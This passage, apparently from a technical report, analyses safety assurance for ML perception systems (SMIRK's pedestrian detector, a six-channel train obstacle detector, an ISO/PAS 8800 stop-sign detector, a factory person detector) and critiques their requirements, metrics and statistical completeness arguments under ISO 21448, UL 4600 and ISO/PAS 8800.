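- in 99% of sequences of five consecutive images, at most one miss of a pedestrian within 80 metres.

They also require the system to recognise pedestrians whatever their size, appearance or upright pose. The word "upright" excludes anyone sitting or lying on the road, including wheelchair users. A simulator's catalogue can also limit which people a safety case considers. Here, the developers based their list of pedestrian types on the catalogue, which gave them eight figures: six adults in ordinary or business clothes, a child and a construction worker.

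The developers chose system tests using equivalence classes, which are groups of inputs that the tester expects the system to treat alike. For example, they divided distance into under 25 metres, 25 to 50 metres and over 50 metres. A tester can then try one or a few examples from each class instead of every possible distance. Testers often add boundary values, such as pedestrians just inside and just outside 50 metres, because errors tend to occur at the edges of classes.

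SMIRK's six properties (starting point, distance, appearance, walking speed, walking direction and car speed) give 2,430 combinations. The developers reduced these to 25 scenarios, which they say cover every pair of values. But 25 scenarios are too few, because six appearances and five walking directions alone make 30 pairs, and each scenario covers only one of them. The scenarios cover 21 of these 30 pairs, and none shows the child or the construction worker walking straight towards the car.

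SMIRK braked at the first opportunity in all 25 scenarios and avoided a collision in 23. In the other two, the pedestrian started only 15 or 20 metres ahead, too close for the car to stop. The developers repeated the scenarios with random changes of up to 10% in the numerical values, and SMIRK passed those tests too. In a further 13 scenarios with objects such as cones and cubes, the car never braked.

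### SMIRK: results by slice

Engineers who had not worked on the model also tested it on 208,884 new images. They reported results for the whole set and for eight slices, meaning subsets whose images share a property such as distance or the pedestrian's sex. The set contains only three pedestrian figures: a woman in business clothes, the child and the construction worker. The "male" slice therefore contains only the construction worker.

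This table gives the share of pedestrians missed per image, calculated from the published counts. The last three rows include all distances.

| Slice | Detector alone | With anomaly filter |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone within 50 m | 0.2% | 3.4% |
| People touching the edge of the image | 16% | 22% |
| Construction worker | 0.1% | 3.8% |
| Woman in business clothes | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Child | 6.1% | 6.4% |

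The engineers concluded that SMIRK met all its requirements. Within 50 metres, the overall miss rate is well below 7%, even with the filter. But the system misses 22% of people at the edge of the image, whom the developers count as occluded because part of the body is out of view. Images of these people are only about 1% of the total, so they hardly affect the average. The developers expected occlusion to cause difficulty and recorded it in a log of erroneous behaviour. Many of these people may not be in the car's path, which would make the misses less dangerous. Still, one requirement is that the system perform as required "in all situations" within the ODD, which is hard to reconcile with a 22% miss rate.

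The result for the construction worker is more worrying because the filter made misses of the worker 48 times as frequent, while misses of the woman barely changed. This is probably because the worker looks unlike the three figures in the training data. The developers needed the filter because the detector alone produced twice as many false positives as they allowed, and the filter did solve that problem. But SMIRK also keeps rejecting any object that the filter has rejected once, so a single error could make it ignore the worker for the rest of the approach.

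Almost all misses of the worker were at close range. Subtracting the misses of the woman and the child from the total within 50 metres leaves at least 2,400 misses of the worker in about 29,000 images. That is a miss rate of more than 8%, above the limit of 7%. The paper checks the requirements separately for children, whom it calls "the most troublesome slice", but not for the worker. The system tests did not reveal the problem either, because the worker appeared in only four of the 25 scenarios and the car braked each time.

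The written requirement for SMIRK allows two or more misses in at most 1% of five-image sequences, but the results table uses a limit of 3%. With the filter, SMIRK has two or more misses in 2.3% of sequences, which meets the limit in the table but not the one in the requirement.

Pooling the results would have hidden the problem with the construction worker, but publishing the results for each slice did not ensure that anyone acted on that problem. A developer should therefore set a pass criterion for each slice before testing and apply it to the complete system, including any filter.

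### Six channels on a freight train

Another way to meet a strict target is to combine several detectors, as in the three-sensor car of Werling and colleagues. Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, applied this idea to unstaffed freight trains running at up to 120 km/h. They used UL 4600 because the railway standards accept redundancy only as protection against random hardware faults, not against the errors of a trained network. UL 4600 sets no numerical limit, so they took one from railway practice. The hazard, reporting a clear track when there is an obstacle, may occur at most 10⁻⁷ times per hour. They consider this rate strict enough because a freight train collision endangers fewer people than a passenger train collision.

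The design has three modules, each with two channels that use separate cameras. One channel analyzes its images with a neural network, and the other uses conventional image-processing software. A module reports an obstacle if either channel detects one, and the train brakes unless all three modules agree that the track is clear. Leaving aside hardware faults, which are insignificant according to the study, the system therefore misses an obstacle only if all six channels miss it.

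Gleirscher and colleagues did not test a detector. They assumed that each channel misses 4% of obstacles, having found from published results that current systems would not get below 2%. They also assumed that the train meets an obstacle or poor visibility twice in 24 hours, and that the channels fail independently. The calculation is then:

- both channels of a module miss: 0.04² = 0.0016;
- all three modules miss: 0.0016³ ≈ 4.1 × 10⁻⁹;
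- hazard rate: 4.1 × 10⁻⁹ × 2/24 ≈ 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour.

This is about 300 times better than required, but a single module would fall far short. The study gives the single module's hazard rate as about 6 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, although the stated inputs yield 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ per hour.

As with the three sensors, the result depends on the channels failing independently. If they do, even a miss rate of 10% for each would give 8 × 10⁻⁸ per hour and meet the limit. But if all six channels always miss a certain type of obstacle, such as a person lying between the rails in dark clothes, the system meets the limit only if this type makes up less than about one in 830,000 obstacles. At two obstacles a day, that is less than one such obstacle every 1,100 years.

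Gleirscher and colleagues propose a test for whether two channels are independent. For each image, an algorithm identifies the pixels essential to each channel's decision, and a statistical test checks whether the two sets are related. If they are, the developer retrains the network or changes its structure. The test could reveal that two channels rely on the same cue. Passing it is weaker evidence that they fail independently, because a dark figure on a dark track is difficult for any camera-based method, whichever pixels it uses. Counting how often both channels miss each type of obstacle would be more direct, but requires many examples of rare obstacles.

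The calculation also covers only misses. Any one of the six channels can stop the train, so if each raised a false alarm in 1% of checks, the train would brake needlessly in nearly 6% of checks.

### When the network groups images differently

Equivalence classes work well for conventional software because a tester can examine the code. If two images take the same path through it, the program handles them the same way. A neural network has no such visible paths. It learns its own features from pixel values rather than from the weather, road and traffic that people use to describe a scene. Abrecht and colleagues point out that people cannot interpret most of these features.

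A tester might therefore treat "wheelchair user, at night, 20 metres away" as one class, while the network has learned to recognise large rear wheels. It would find people in manual chairs seen from the side but miss people in powered chairs, which often have small wheels. One successful test with a manual chair would be little evidence that the network detects the rest of the class. SMIRK's slice of people at the edge of the image shows the same problem. The detector finds 84% of them, but it would find all or none if it treated them all alike.

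Gleirscher and colleagues propose deriving the classes from the trained network instead. They treat the network as a chain of smooth mathematical functions. Two obstacle images belong to the same class if one can be changed continuously into the other without altering the network's output along the way. They belong to different classes if every continuous path between them passes through images that the network classifies as clear track.

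The tester then draws random images of obstacles until every class has appeared at least once. This is the coupon collector's problem, named after the task of completing a set by buying random packets. If class i appears with probability pᵢ, the expected number of draws is

E = ∫₀^∞ [1 − Π(1 − e^(−pᵢx))] dx,

where the product runs over all classes. With ten equally common classes, E is about 29. The tester next assumes that there is one more class, consisting of obstacles that the network misses, and calculates how many draws it would take to find it. If it makes up one image in 1,000, E rises to about 1,000. When enough further draws reveal no such class, the tester can conclude with a stated confidence that none of that frequency exists.

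*A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks*, by Peleska, Brüning and colleagues (2023), develops the method further. They argue that testers must take the network's internal structure into account to show that their tests have covered it. This answers the objection to classes chosen by people, but testers still need rare examples. A tester needs about 3,000 independent draws to be 95% sure of getting at least one example of something that appears in one image in 1,000. If the image collection contains no wheelchair users, drawing more images from it won't reveal whether the network misses them. A large network might also have too many classes to cover.

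Abrecht and colleagues recommend a less formal approach. They keep slices that people can understand and add test sets designed to measure robustness. They also want developers to record data in many real situations, so that it includes details nobody thought to specify. They consider test tracks and synthetic images less suitable for this. This preference conflicts with the need to stage encounters with wheelchair users. Developers can reduce the conflict by staging the encounters on different streets and nights, with many different people and chairs.

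The tester can also improve the classes by examining the misses. If the detector misses ten of 600 wheelchair users, and eight of those ten are in powered chairs, the tester should make powered chairs a separate class and test it with new encounters. Showing a miss rate below one in 200 for that class alone would take another 600 encounters. Doing the same for each of SMIRK's 2,430 combinations would take nearly 1.5 million encounters, so the developer has to decide which classes matter enough to test separately and justify that choice in the safety case.

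## A published example: a road-sign detector under ISO/PAS 8800

In January 2025 BSI, the British standards body, published a report in which Hawkins applies ISO/PAS 8800 to a neural network that finds road signs in a self-driving car's camera images. The example covers this one component, from its safety requirements to its test results. Hawkins gives no measured miss rate, so the report is a useful example of how a team might apply the standard, but it isn't evidence that the detector is safe.

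### From missed stop signs to three requirements

Conventional software first adjusts each camera image and may reject it for being too dark or noisy. The network then draws boxes around the signs and labels them, and the driving software combines the results with other information. Hawkins follows one type of sign, the stop sign.

The analysis starts with a limit on how many stop signs the vehicle may miss per 1,000 miles. Hawkins gives no figure for it. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) uses the same example and suggests that a figure could come from a comparison with a careful and competent human driver. If the limit were one missed sign and the car met 100 stop signs in that distance (both invented figures), the probability of missing any given sign could be at most 1%.

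The camera records each sign in many frames, so the team also has to work out how many detections the car needs, and from how far away, to stop comfortably. Hawkins arrives at three requirements:

- The detector finds stop signs on the car's planned path, in the correct location, in 95% of the frames in which one is within 80 metres.
- Where there is no stop sign, it reports one in less than 1% of frames.
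- It places each stop sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

The limit on false detections follows the wording of Paterson and colleagues. Hawkins's version bars the detector from reporting an absent sign "with a probability > 99% per frame", which a developer could read as a ban on only the most confident false detections. Even under the stricter wording, a 1% rate at ten frames a second produces a false stop sign every ten seconds on average, so the car must not brake for one detection alone. Hawkins allows for this, since the driving software can wait for further frames or check the car's GPS location.

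Neither publication shows how the 95% follows from the limit on missed signs, or what speed and braking performance the 80 metres is based on. Werling and colleagues criticised this same missing step between the vehicle's target and the component's.

Hawkins then turns the three requirements into one that suits machine learning, a mean average precision (mAP) of at least 0.90 for stop signs. A robustness requirement applies the same threshold across six features of the surroundings. Rain, fog and the angle of glare have four levels each, while ambient light, obscuration of the sign and damage to it have three each, which gives 1,728 combinations.

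### Where the example goes beyond an average

The score covers only stop signs, so good results on thousands of speed-limit signs can't hide a failure to detect stop signs. The robustness requirement also names the conditions in which the detector must work, but Hawkins doesn't specify whether it must reach 0.90 in each combination of conditions or only over all of them together. A detector that fails on obscured signs in the dark would fall short under the first reading but could still pass under the second.

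The tests are deliberately harder than ordinary driving. People who had no part in developing the model assemble the verification data and include images from the extremes of each range. Domain experts help them add combinations of conditions that have proved difficult for human drivers or earlier automated vehicles, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and low light.

The team also adds increasing amounts of artificial haze to the images to find the point at which the detector stops meeting its requirement. The chosen model keeps an mAP of 0.9 up to a haze level of 0.5. This is more useful than a single pass mark because the vehicle's designers learn roughly where the detector's limit lies.

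To use that limit, though, they have to know how thick the fog is at 0.5. The figure is a setting in the image software, and Hawkins doesn't relate it to visibility in metres or to the "low", "medium" and "high" fog of the robustness requirement. Paterson and colleagues call the plot illustrative and point out that the detector meets the requirement only if 0.5 exceeds the fog it will encounter in normal operation. If it doesn't, the AI team has to report the shortfall to the vehicle team. Hawkins mentions that the system could then be allowed to operate only up to a certain level of fog.

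DeepCert, the tool behind this analysis, can also prove that haze below a given level won't change the network's classification of a particular image. These proofs cover only the images in the verification set, so they offer no assurance about kinds of signs missing from it.

The grid of conditions is also too large for the data. Hawkins requires images of every viable combination, but there are 1,728 combinations and an average of only about 1,200 images per class. Unless many combinations are impossible in practice, a typical class can't have even one image of each. Hawkins reports only a shortage of heavy rain, which can be found by counting each feature separately. Those counts wouldn't show whether a combination was missing, such as badly damaged stop signs in heavy rain.

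### The merged wildlife signs

One data requirement is to have the same number of samples of every sign in the UK's traffic sign regulations. The team finds too few images of signs warning of particular kinds of wildlife, so it puts these signs into a single class. It also discards some of the plentiful images of speed-limit signs, and then treats the dataset as balanced.

The merger improves the count without adding any images. Suppose the new class contains 1,150 images of deer signs and 50 of toad signs (invented figures). A detector that finds every deer sign and misses every toad sign has a recall of 96% for the class, and nobody can tell from that figure which sign it misses. The dataset also still fails the requirement as written, which applies to each sign in the regulations, not to each class the team defines.

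There can be good reasons to merge two classes, as with counting wheelchair users as pedestrians, but the developer then needs separate labels for testing to show that the detector finds both kinds about equally well. Hawkins gives only balance as the reason for merging. If a taxi developer followed this example, the data report could stop showing a shortage of wheelchair users, while the taxi would miss as many of them as before.

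Counting the images in each class can also miss some signs entirely. The images come from German roads, and the team removes signs that the UK doesn't use, but Hawkins doesn't describe a search for UK signs that Germany lacks. The dataset would contain no images of such a sign, so there would be no class with a low count to notice.

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, whose first author is Hawkins, offers a better way to handle scarce classes. A developer that can't obtain a balanced dataset should record the imbalance and justify using the data anyway. This lets an assessor see the shortage, though it doesn't produce more toad signs either.

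### A sign missed in every frame

The requirement to detect stop signs in 95% of frames can hide a more dangerous failure. Suppose a car passes 1,000 stop signs and each is within 80 metres for 60 frames, which is about right for a car travelling at 30 miles per hour with a camera that records ten frames a second. Fifty of the signs have a type of damage, such as badly faded paint, that makes the detector miss them in every frame. It finds the other 950 in every frame. The share of frames with a correct detection is then

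(950 × 60) / (1,000 × 60) = 95%.

The detector meets the requirement, but the car still misses one stop sign in twenty entirely. At 100 stop signs per 1,000 miles, it would miss five over that distance, while the invented limit is one.

If the same 5% miss rate were spread randomly across all frames, the chance of missing a sign in all 60 would be 0.05⁶⁰, which is practically zero. The requirement therefore allows both a detector that misses no signs and one that misses 50 in 1,000.

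The result can get worse when signs appear in different numbers of frames. If the car approaches the damaged signs at twice the speed, on rural roads for example, each appears in half as many frames as the others. The detector could then miss nearly one sign in ten and still reach 95%. When a car waits in a queue near an easily visible sign, it also adds hundreds of successful frames to the average.

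Testers also need to account for images that the conventional software rejects. If they count only the frames that reach the network, their calculation omits any sign too dark to pass the filter. They could easily overlook these signs because, according to *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles*, developers assess pre-processing without AI under ISO 26262, even when it belongs to an AI system.

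Hawkins comes close to avoiding the problem by explaining that a system architect can specify how many frames of detection the car needs for each stop sign, which is the right unit. Paterson and colleagues require the detector to find "any stop sign" in 95% of frames, which could even mean 95% of the frames for each sign separately. On that reading, the detector in this example fails. A developer could remove the doubt by limiting the share of signs that the detector fails to find in enough frames before the car has to brake.

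Another solution is to limit misses across a sequence of frames. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* allows SMIRK to miss a person in more than one frame in at most 1% of five-frame sequences. The road-sign detector would fail such a test because it misses the sign in all five frames in about 5% of sequences.

### Does an mAP of 0.90 imply the three requirements?

Hawkins argues that a suitable limit on mAP can represent an acceptable trade-off between missed signs, false detections and position errors. But a trade-off lets a good result on one measure make up for a poor result on another, which the three safety requirements don't allow.

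For a single class, mAP is the area under the precision-recall curve. A detector that finds nine stop signs in ten, never finds the tenth and raises no false alarms scores 0.90. It meets the mAP requirement but not the requirement to detect signs in 95% of frames.

A detector can also have a high mAP and still report too many false signs. Suppose a test set has 1,000 frames with a stop sign and 1,000 without. The detector finds 950 of the signs and reports 50 that don't exist, a precision of 95%. If its precision is at least that high at every stricter confidence threshold, its mAP is at least 0.95 × 0.95, or just over 0.90. But if the 50 false detections are in 50 different frames without a stop sign, the detector reports a false sign in 5% of those frames, five times the limit.

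The link to position is even weaker. Testers compare the detector's box with the marked box using intersection over union, which is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. This measure compares areas in pixels, but the position error caused by a one-pixel mistake grows with distance. Suppose the car estimates a sign's distance from its apparent size, and a sign 80 metres away is 9.4 pixels wide. A box one pixel too narrow and one pixel too short still has an overlap of about 80%, well above the commonly used threshold of 50%. But the car would place the sign about ten metres too far away, when the limit is 1.2 metres. For a sign ten metres away, the same one-pixel error would shift the estimate by only about 14 centimetres.

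Hawkins acknowledges that the team has to justify the 0.90. According to the report, the team should calculate distances from the video images and show that an overlap poor enough to violate the mAP requirement also violates the limit on position. This would show that a detector that fails the mAP requirement misplaces signs, but the safety argument needs to show that a detector that meets it places them correctly. The sign at 80 metres is a counterexample, because its box counts as correct but its position is ten metres out. Neither publication does the calculation for either claim.

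Paterson and colleagues themselves write that a single value can rarely define a safe level of performance. The AMLAS guidance warns that relying too heavily on one measure tends to produce systems that meet their acceptance criteria but behave in unintended ways. It would be simpler to test the three requirements directly and keep mAP for comparing models during development. SMIRK's developers set separate limits in this way, including a 50-centimetre limit on position error.

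### Which clauses would expose the losses?

Hawkins states that the example covers a single iteration and not every requirement of ISO/PAS 8800, and expects a full development to return to each stage many times. An omission from the example is therefore not necessarily a fault in the standard. Hawkins also lists the binding requirements for each stage, and a team that applied them fully would have several chances to find these problems. Slides from exida (2025), a functional safety company, give the clause titles, which show where each requirement belongs.

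The mAP problem should be the first one found. Under Clause 9, on deriving requirements, the developer has to justify that the refined requirements are reasonable for achieving the ones allocated to the AI system. A reviewer could use any of the three counterexamples to reject the 0.90. If nobody did, a tester could still find the problem during validation under Clause 12, which has to confirm that the integrated system fulfils the allocated requirements. A tester who measured false detections at that point would find the 5%.

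The safety analysis of the dataset under Clause 11 is the step that matters for the wildlife signs. If the team did this analysis before merging the classes, it would find the scarce signs by applying the guideword "less" in the hazard and operability study that Abbaspour and colleagues describe. But the team has to address only gaps that could violate an AI safety requirement, and all three requirements in the example concern stop signs. It would first need a requirement for wildlife signs under Clause 9. Without one, the team could find the shortage and correctly conclude that it violates no AI safety requirement.

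The sign missed in every frame is the hardest to catch because the fault lies in the allocated requirement itself, so the detector would meet the 95% figure and pass validation. A developer could still discover the failure in two ways. Clause 12 requires test cases to draw on an appropriate combination of established methods, which include equivalence classes and boundary values. Damage to the sign is already one of the features in the grid, so a tester who scored badly damaged signs separately would find the failure. Clause 9 also requires the AI team to report when the system meets its requirements in only part of the input space, which means checking parts of that space separately. If neither reveals the failure, someone has to count missed signs per 1,000 miles on the whole vehicle, as part of validation under ISO 21448.

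A numerical limit would make the check harder to skip. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* caps differences in accuracy at 2%. That cap is loose, but applying it across the levels of damage would reveal a detector that never detects badly faded signs.

### The method behind the example

The use case closely follows AMLAS, which Hawkins and five colleagues at the University of York published in 2021, before ISO/PAS 8800 existed. The six stages of AMLAS are defining the scope, setting requirements, managing data, training the model, verifying it and deploying it. Each stage produces documents that fill in a template for part of the safety argument, such as the claim that the data are sufficient. The BSI report uses the same kinds of data requirement and, like AMLAS, divides the data into development, internal test and verification sets.

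AMLAS includes several safeguards that the use case leaves out. It requires performance requirements to relate to the outputs that matter for safety, and "not just generic performance measures". mAP is a generic measure in this sense. AMLAS also notes that some errors are worse than others. Reading a 40 mph sign as 30 mph does less harm than reading it as 70 mph, but a plain error count treats them alike. In another example, developers set a minimum accuracy for each of ten classes and choose among five models that all meet it. Each model is best at a different class, so someone has to decide openly which class matters more.

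AMLAS's method of validating requirements may be the most useful of these safeguards for the stop sign. Besides expert review, it suggests simulating a system that meets the machine-learning requirements but does not exceed them. A developer could simulate a detector with an mAP of 0.90 and drive the virtual car past 1,000 stop signs. If the simulation scattered the detector's errors at random over the frames, the car would probably stop every time. To find the weakness, the developer would have to concentrate the errors on particular signs.

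Paterson and colleagues also take the road-sign example further than the BSI report, into deployment. The car's computer needs a lighter version of the software, which stores the network's weights less precisely and may perform worse. The team reruns its verification on the car's hardware to check that the three safety requirements still hold. The rerun should again report results for a rare class separately, because a small overall loss of accuracy could fall mostly on signs that the network only just recognised before.

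### A person detector in a factory

Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl and colleagues (2026) applied the ISO/PAS 8800 lifecycle outside the car industry in *Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments*. Their system uses three ceiling cameras to monitor a robot arm. It must stop the arm when a person comes near, but must not stop it for the driverless carts that share the floor. They consider mAP unsuitable as a safety measure because it obscures critical errors, so they count missed people instead.

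On a test set with many difficult images, the detector missed 1,897 of 7,532 people, a miss rate of about 25%. The target was fewer than 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour. Kurzidem and colleagues propose combining nine consecutive frames, since the chance of missing a person in all nine would be 0.25⁹, or about 4 × 10⁻⁶. They stress that this works only if the misses are independent.

Their own results suggest that the misses are not independent from frame to frame. The detector had trouble with people in unusual poses, such as bending down to tie a shoe, and with people carrying a box that hid most of their body. Someone who crouches for several seconds looks much the same in all nine frames, so the detector may well miss them in all nine, just as the car misses the faded stop sign in all 60.

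The calculation also compares a probability per group of nine frames with a limit per hour. At an assumed ten frames a second, an hour contains 4,000 groups. If a person were near the arm the whole time, the system would miss them in all nine frames of a group about 0.016 times an hour, even if errors were independent. If each of these misses counted as a dangerous failure, the rate would be roughly 1,600 times the limit.

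Kurzidem and colleagues change the system to address the systematic misses. The three cameras make it less likely that a box hides someone from every angle, and conventional motion detection is a fallback when the network fails to recognise a person. Motion detection should help with a worker who bends down, but probably not with one who lies still on the floor. Kurzidem and colleagues leave evaluating these measures to another iteration of the lifecycle.

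## Arguing about scenarios nobody has listed, before and after release

Kurzidem and colleagues could plan for workers who crouch or carry boxes because they had seen their detector miss such people. The taxi's developer also has to argue about objects and situations that nobody on the team has seen or thought of. Each of the three standards approaches this partly through evidence gathered before release and partly through monitoring afterwards.

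### The four scenario areas

ISO 21448 sorts the scenarios a vehicle may meet in its ODD by whether the developer knows of them and whether the vehicle behaves hazardously in them. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* gives the numbering:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1 | Area 2 |
| Unknown | Area 4 | Area 3 |

The aim is to reduce the risk in Areas 2 and 3. If the developer discovers that the taxi misses wheelchair users at night, that scenario moves from Area 3 to Area 2, but the risk to them stays the same. The risk falls when a better detector handles the scenario, which then moves to Area 1.

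"Known" is harder to define than "hazardous". *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) counts a scenario as known if it comes from real-world observation, an existing database or expert knowledge. But a team that has listed "pedestrian crossing at night" and tested only people on foot may well put the whole entry in Area 1. A wheelchair user crossing at night would then be recorded under Area 1 despite belonging in Area 3, and the team would have no reason to re-examine the case.

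### Clause 11: evidence about unknown scenarios

Clause 11 of ISO 21448:2022 covers Area 3, the unknown hazardous scenarios. As quoted in *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024), it says the evaluation "shall demonstrate" that the remaining risk from these scenarios meets the acceptance criteria "with sufficient confidence". The word "shall" makes this a requirement, but the quoted wording doesn't define "sufficient".

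One of the methods the clause offers is to vary the parameters of scenarios, systematically or at random, so that they cover a diverse set of real situations. For the taxi, a simulator could vary the street lighting, the taxi's speed and the distance at which someone steps out. According to *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?*, reconstructing recorded traffic gives known scenarios, while varying the parameters of those reconstructions can give unknown ones. Optimisation methods mostly produce hazardous scenarios, and experts mostly write scenarios that are both known and hazardous.

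However, this method varies only the parameters that someone has included. A simulator without a wheelchair in its catalogue will never generate one. Also, if the taxi fails in 2% of simulated scenarios, engineers cannot convert that into failures per hour unless the simulator draws scenarios as often as they occur on the road.

Driving on real roads does produce a rate, and it includes objects that nobody listed. This supports a claim about an upper limit, for example that hazardous behaviour occurs less than once in a given number of hours, with 95% confidence. To show directly that the taxi meets the invented budget of one harm in 100 million hours, the developer would need about 300 million hours without harm. A fleet of 1,000 taxis driving 16 hours a day would take more than 50 years to drive that many hours. Werling and colleagues call this problem the "approval trap".

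A developer will therefore rely mostly on the earlier method of breaking the harm rate into factors, but can only guess the chance of harm from an object nobody has identified.

### Clause 12: the release judgement

Clause 12 of ISO 21448 brings together the evidence on known and unknown scenarios. It was titled "Criteria for SOTIF release" in the 2021 draft and "Evaluation of the achievement of the SOTIF" in the 2022 edition, where it ends in a recommendation for release.

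The claim at this point is that no unreasonable risk remains. Like the acceptance criterion, it need not be numerical. The draft's informative annex has about twenty pages of examples showing how to set out the argument in goal structuring notation, a type of diagram that links each claim to the reasoning and evidence under it. An assessor can use such a diagram to see how much evidence supports the branch on unknown scenarios, which in many projects will probably have the least.

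### Clause 13: monitoring after release

Clause 13 requires the developer to define a field monitoring process before release and run it while the vehicles are in use. Even after completing Clauses 5 to 12, the developer may have to reconsider the risk if new hazards or triggering conditions are found, or if traffic rules or the surroundings change. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* adds that monitoring includes checking how accurate the risk estimate at release was.

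*Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* lists events that an onboard monitor could record, such as an emergency reaction by the system, an unexpected takeover by the driver, or a stop because the trip could not safely continue. These events occur only if the system or a driver notices the danger. If the taxi passes half a metre from a wheelchair user whom it never detected, it makes no emergency stop and there is no driver to take over, so the record looks like that of any other trip. To find such a case, the developer would have to review ordinary recordings or follow up complaints from the public.

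### UL 4600: measuring the assumptions

Under UL 4600, a vehicle is safe if the remaining risk of the whole system is acceptable. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* contrasts this with the car industry's usual practice of reducing risk one identified hazard at a time. The risk of the whole system includes the risk from hazards that nobody identified, so a developer can't use the lack of a prompt as a reason to leave them out of the safety case. UL's statement that its prompt lists are not exhaustive supports the same conclusion.

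Nobody can list the unknown hazards, but the developer can state assumptions about them in the safety case, such as how often the taxi will meet an object it doesn't recognise. UL 4600 uses safety performance indicators (SPIs) to test such assumptions. In a presentation on the standard, Fratrik and Nneji (2020) describe SPIs as checking whether the system behaves safely, whether the assumptions in the safety case are true and whether field data look as expected. When an SPI raises an alert, the developer finds and fixes the root cause, which may lie in the training data, the tests or the operating procedures.

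An SPI for unclassified objects could work as follows, with invented figures:

- Claim in the safety case: the taxi meets an object in its path that it can't classify at most once in 1,000 hours.
- Measurement: the number of objects that the lidar tracks in the taxi's path for at least a second while the classifier labels them "unknown".
- Alert: 16 or more such objects in 10,000 hours of fleet driving.

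If the claim is true, the fleet should find on average at most about ten such objects in 10,000 hours, and 16 or more would occur by chance less than 5% of the time. If the real rate is twice as high, the count has about an 84% chance of reaching 16 and triggering the alert. A fleet of 1,000 taxis drives 10,000 hours in less than a day, so the developer would learn quickly that the assumption was wrong. An ordinary count of unknown objects does not test the assumption in this way, because nobody has said in advance what number would be too high.

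This SPI counts only objects that the classifier labels "unknown", so it misses objects that the network confidently mislabels, such as a wheelchair user labelled "cyclist", and objects that the lidar doesn't track at all. The developer needs a second SPI for these cases, such as the number of errors that reviewers find in a random sample of recordings. It would be slower and more expensive, since reviewers have to watch a lot of uneventful driving.

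### ISO/PAS 8800: an argument that has to be kept current

Clause 8 of ISO/PAS 8800 covers the assurance argument for the AI system. ISO's preview lists parts on the argument's context, categories of evidence, numerical targets and qualitative arguments, and evaluating the finished argument. The taxi's numerical evidence would include miss rates for the listed classes. For everything else, the evidence would be largely qualitative, such as an account of how the team searched for triggering conditions and who checked its list.

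The context includes the conditions under which the argument is supposed to hold. If the developer's input space covers only standing and walking people, an argument built on it gives no assurance about seated people, however low the miss rates are.

Clause 14, which covers operation, calls for continual, periodic re-evaluation of the assurance argument (14.5). Its later parts cover collecting field data (14.7), evaluating the risk from a problem found there (14.8.1), taking countermeasures (14.8.2), and then retraining, revalidating, reapproving and redeploying the model (14.8.3).

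Suppose the taxi fleet's recordings show that the detector misses half of all people on mobility scooters. A taxi encounters such a person in its path once in 100,000 hours, and one miss in ten causes harm. The risk is 10⁻⁵ × 0.5 × 0.1 = 5 × 10⁻⁷ harms per hour, 50 times the whole vehicle's budget. The developer can't reasonably leave the service unchanged while it collects images and retrains the network, so it needs a faster countermeasure, such as lowering speeds or serving fewer streets. Once retrained, the network has to pass the tests for every other class again before anyone approves it.

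### A heavy tail in numbers

Finding and fixing problems works well if there are few of them. Suppose instead that the taxi's streets contain 1,000 unlisted types of object that the taxi handles badly, and that it meets each type once in a million hours. It then meets one of these objects every 1,000 hours, or about ten in 10,000 hours of driving, and the ten are nearly always of different types. If the developer fixes all ten perfectly, 990 types remain, and the rate of encounters falls by about 1%, from one in 1,000 hours to one in 1,010.

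A distribution is heavy-tailed when rare events together make up a substantial share of the total. The table compares three cases with the same initial rate of one surprise per 1,000 hours. The last column assumes that the developer fixes every type of surprise the fleet has encountered by then.

| Unlisted types | Each met once in | Cut in the rate from fixing what 10,000 hours reveals | Driving needed to halve the rate |
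|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10,000 hours | 63% | 7,000 hours |
| 1,000 | 1 million hours | 1% | 690,000 hours |
| 100,000 | 100 million hours | 0.01% | 69 million hours |

With 1,000 taxis on the road, the second case is manageable, since the fleet drives 690,000 hours in about six weeks. The third would take the same fleet about 12 years. Yet after the first 10,000 hours, the developer could hardly tell these two cases apart, because each would have produced about ten surprises, almost certainly all different. A developer who has fixed how the taxi handles ten strange objects therefore doesn't know whether it has become noticeably safer.

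### Statistical arguments for completeness

Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019), in *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?*, tried to determine when a developer can stop collecting driving data. They sorted recorded driving into scenario types, such as lane changes and cut-ins, and used the coupon collector's calculation that Gleirscher and colleagues later applied to classes of images. They assumed there was one unseen type, and that each recorded scenario had probability p of belonging to it.

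In one of their motorway examples, there are 45 known types and p is one in 10,000. A developer would need 46,561 recorded scenarios to have a 99% chance of seeing them all. The example has 50,000 recordings, so Hauer and colleagues consider the list complete down to that frequency. For a type that makes up one scenario in 100,000, the required number rises to 512,982, so the developer would have to keep recording.

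When the hypothetical type is much rarer than all the others, the result depends almost entirely on it, and the earlier formula for test distance gives nearly the same answer. With p in place of the accepted rate and α at 1%, the formula gives about 46,100 for the first case and about 460,500 for the second, so the published figure for the second is about 11% too high. The results for two of the study's other distributions, with the same p, agree with the formula.

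The calculation shows that if a new type of this frequency existed, the recordings would have had a 99% chance of including it. Hauer and colleagues conclude that there is a 99% probability that no such type exists, which is more than the calculation supports. If 100 such types existed, the developer would on average still have missed one.

The method also assumes that recordings are independent and that they come from the roads where the vehicle will drive. Hauer and colleagues warn that more driving in flat country is unlikely to reveal scenarios common in the mountains. They take p and the confidence level as given but concede that both are hard to choose. Three of their four distributions are invented, so the study shows how to do the calculation, but not how many scenario types real traffic contains.

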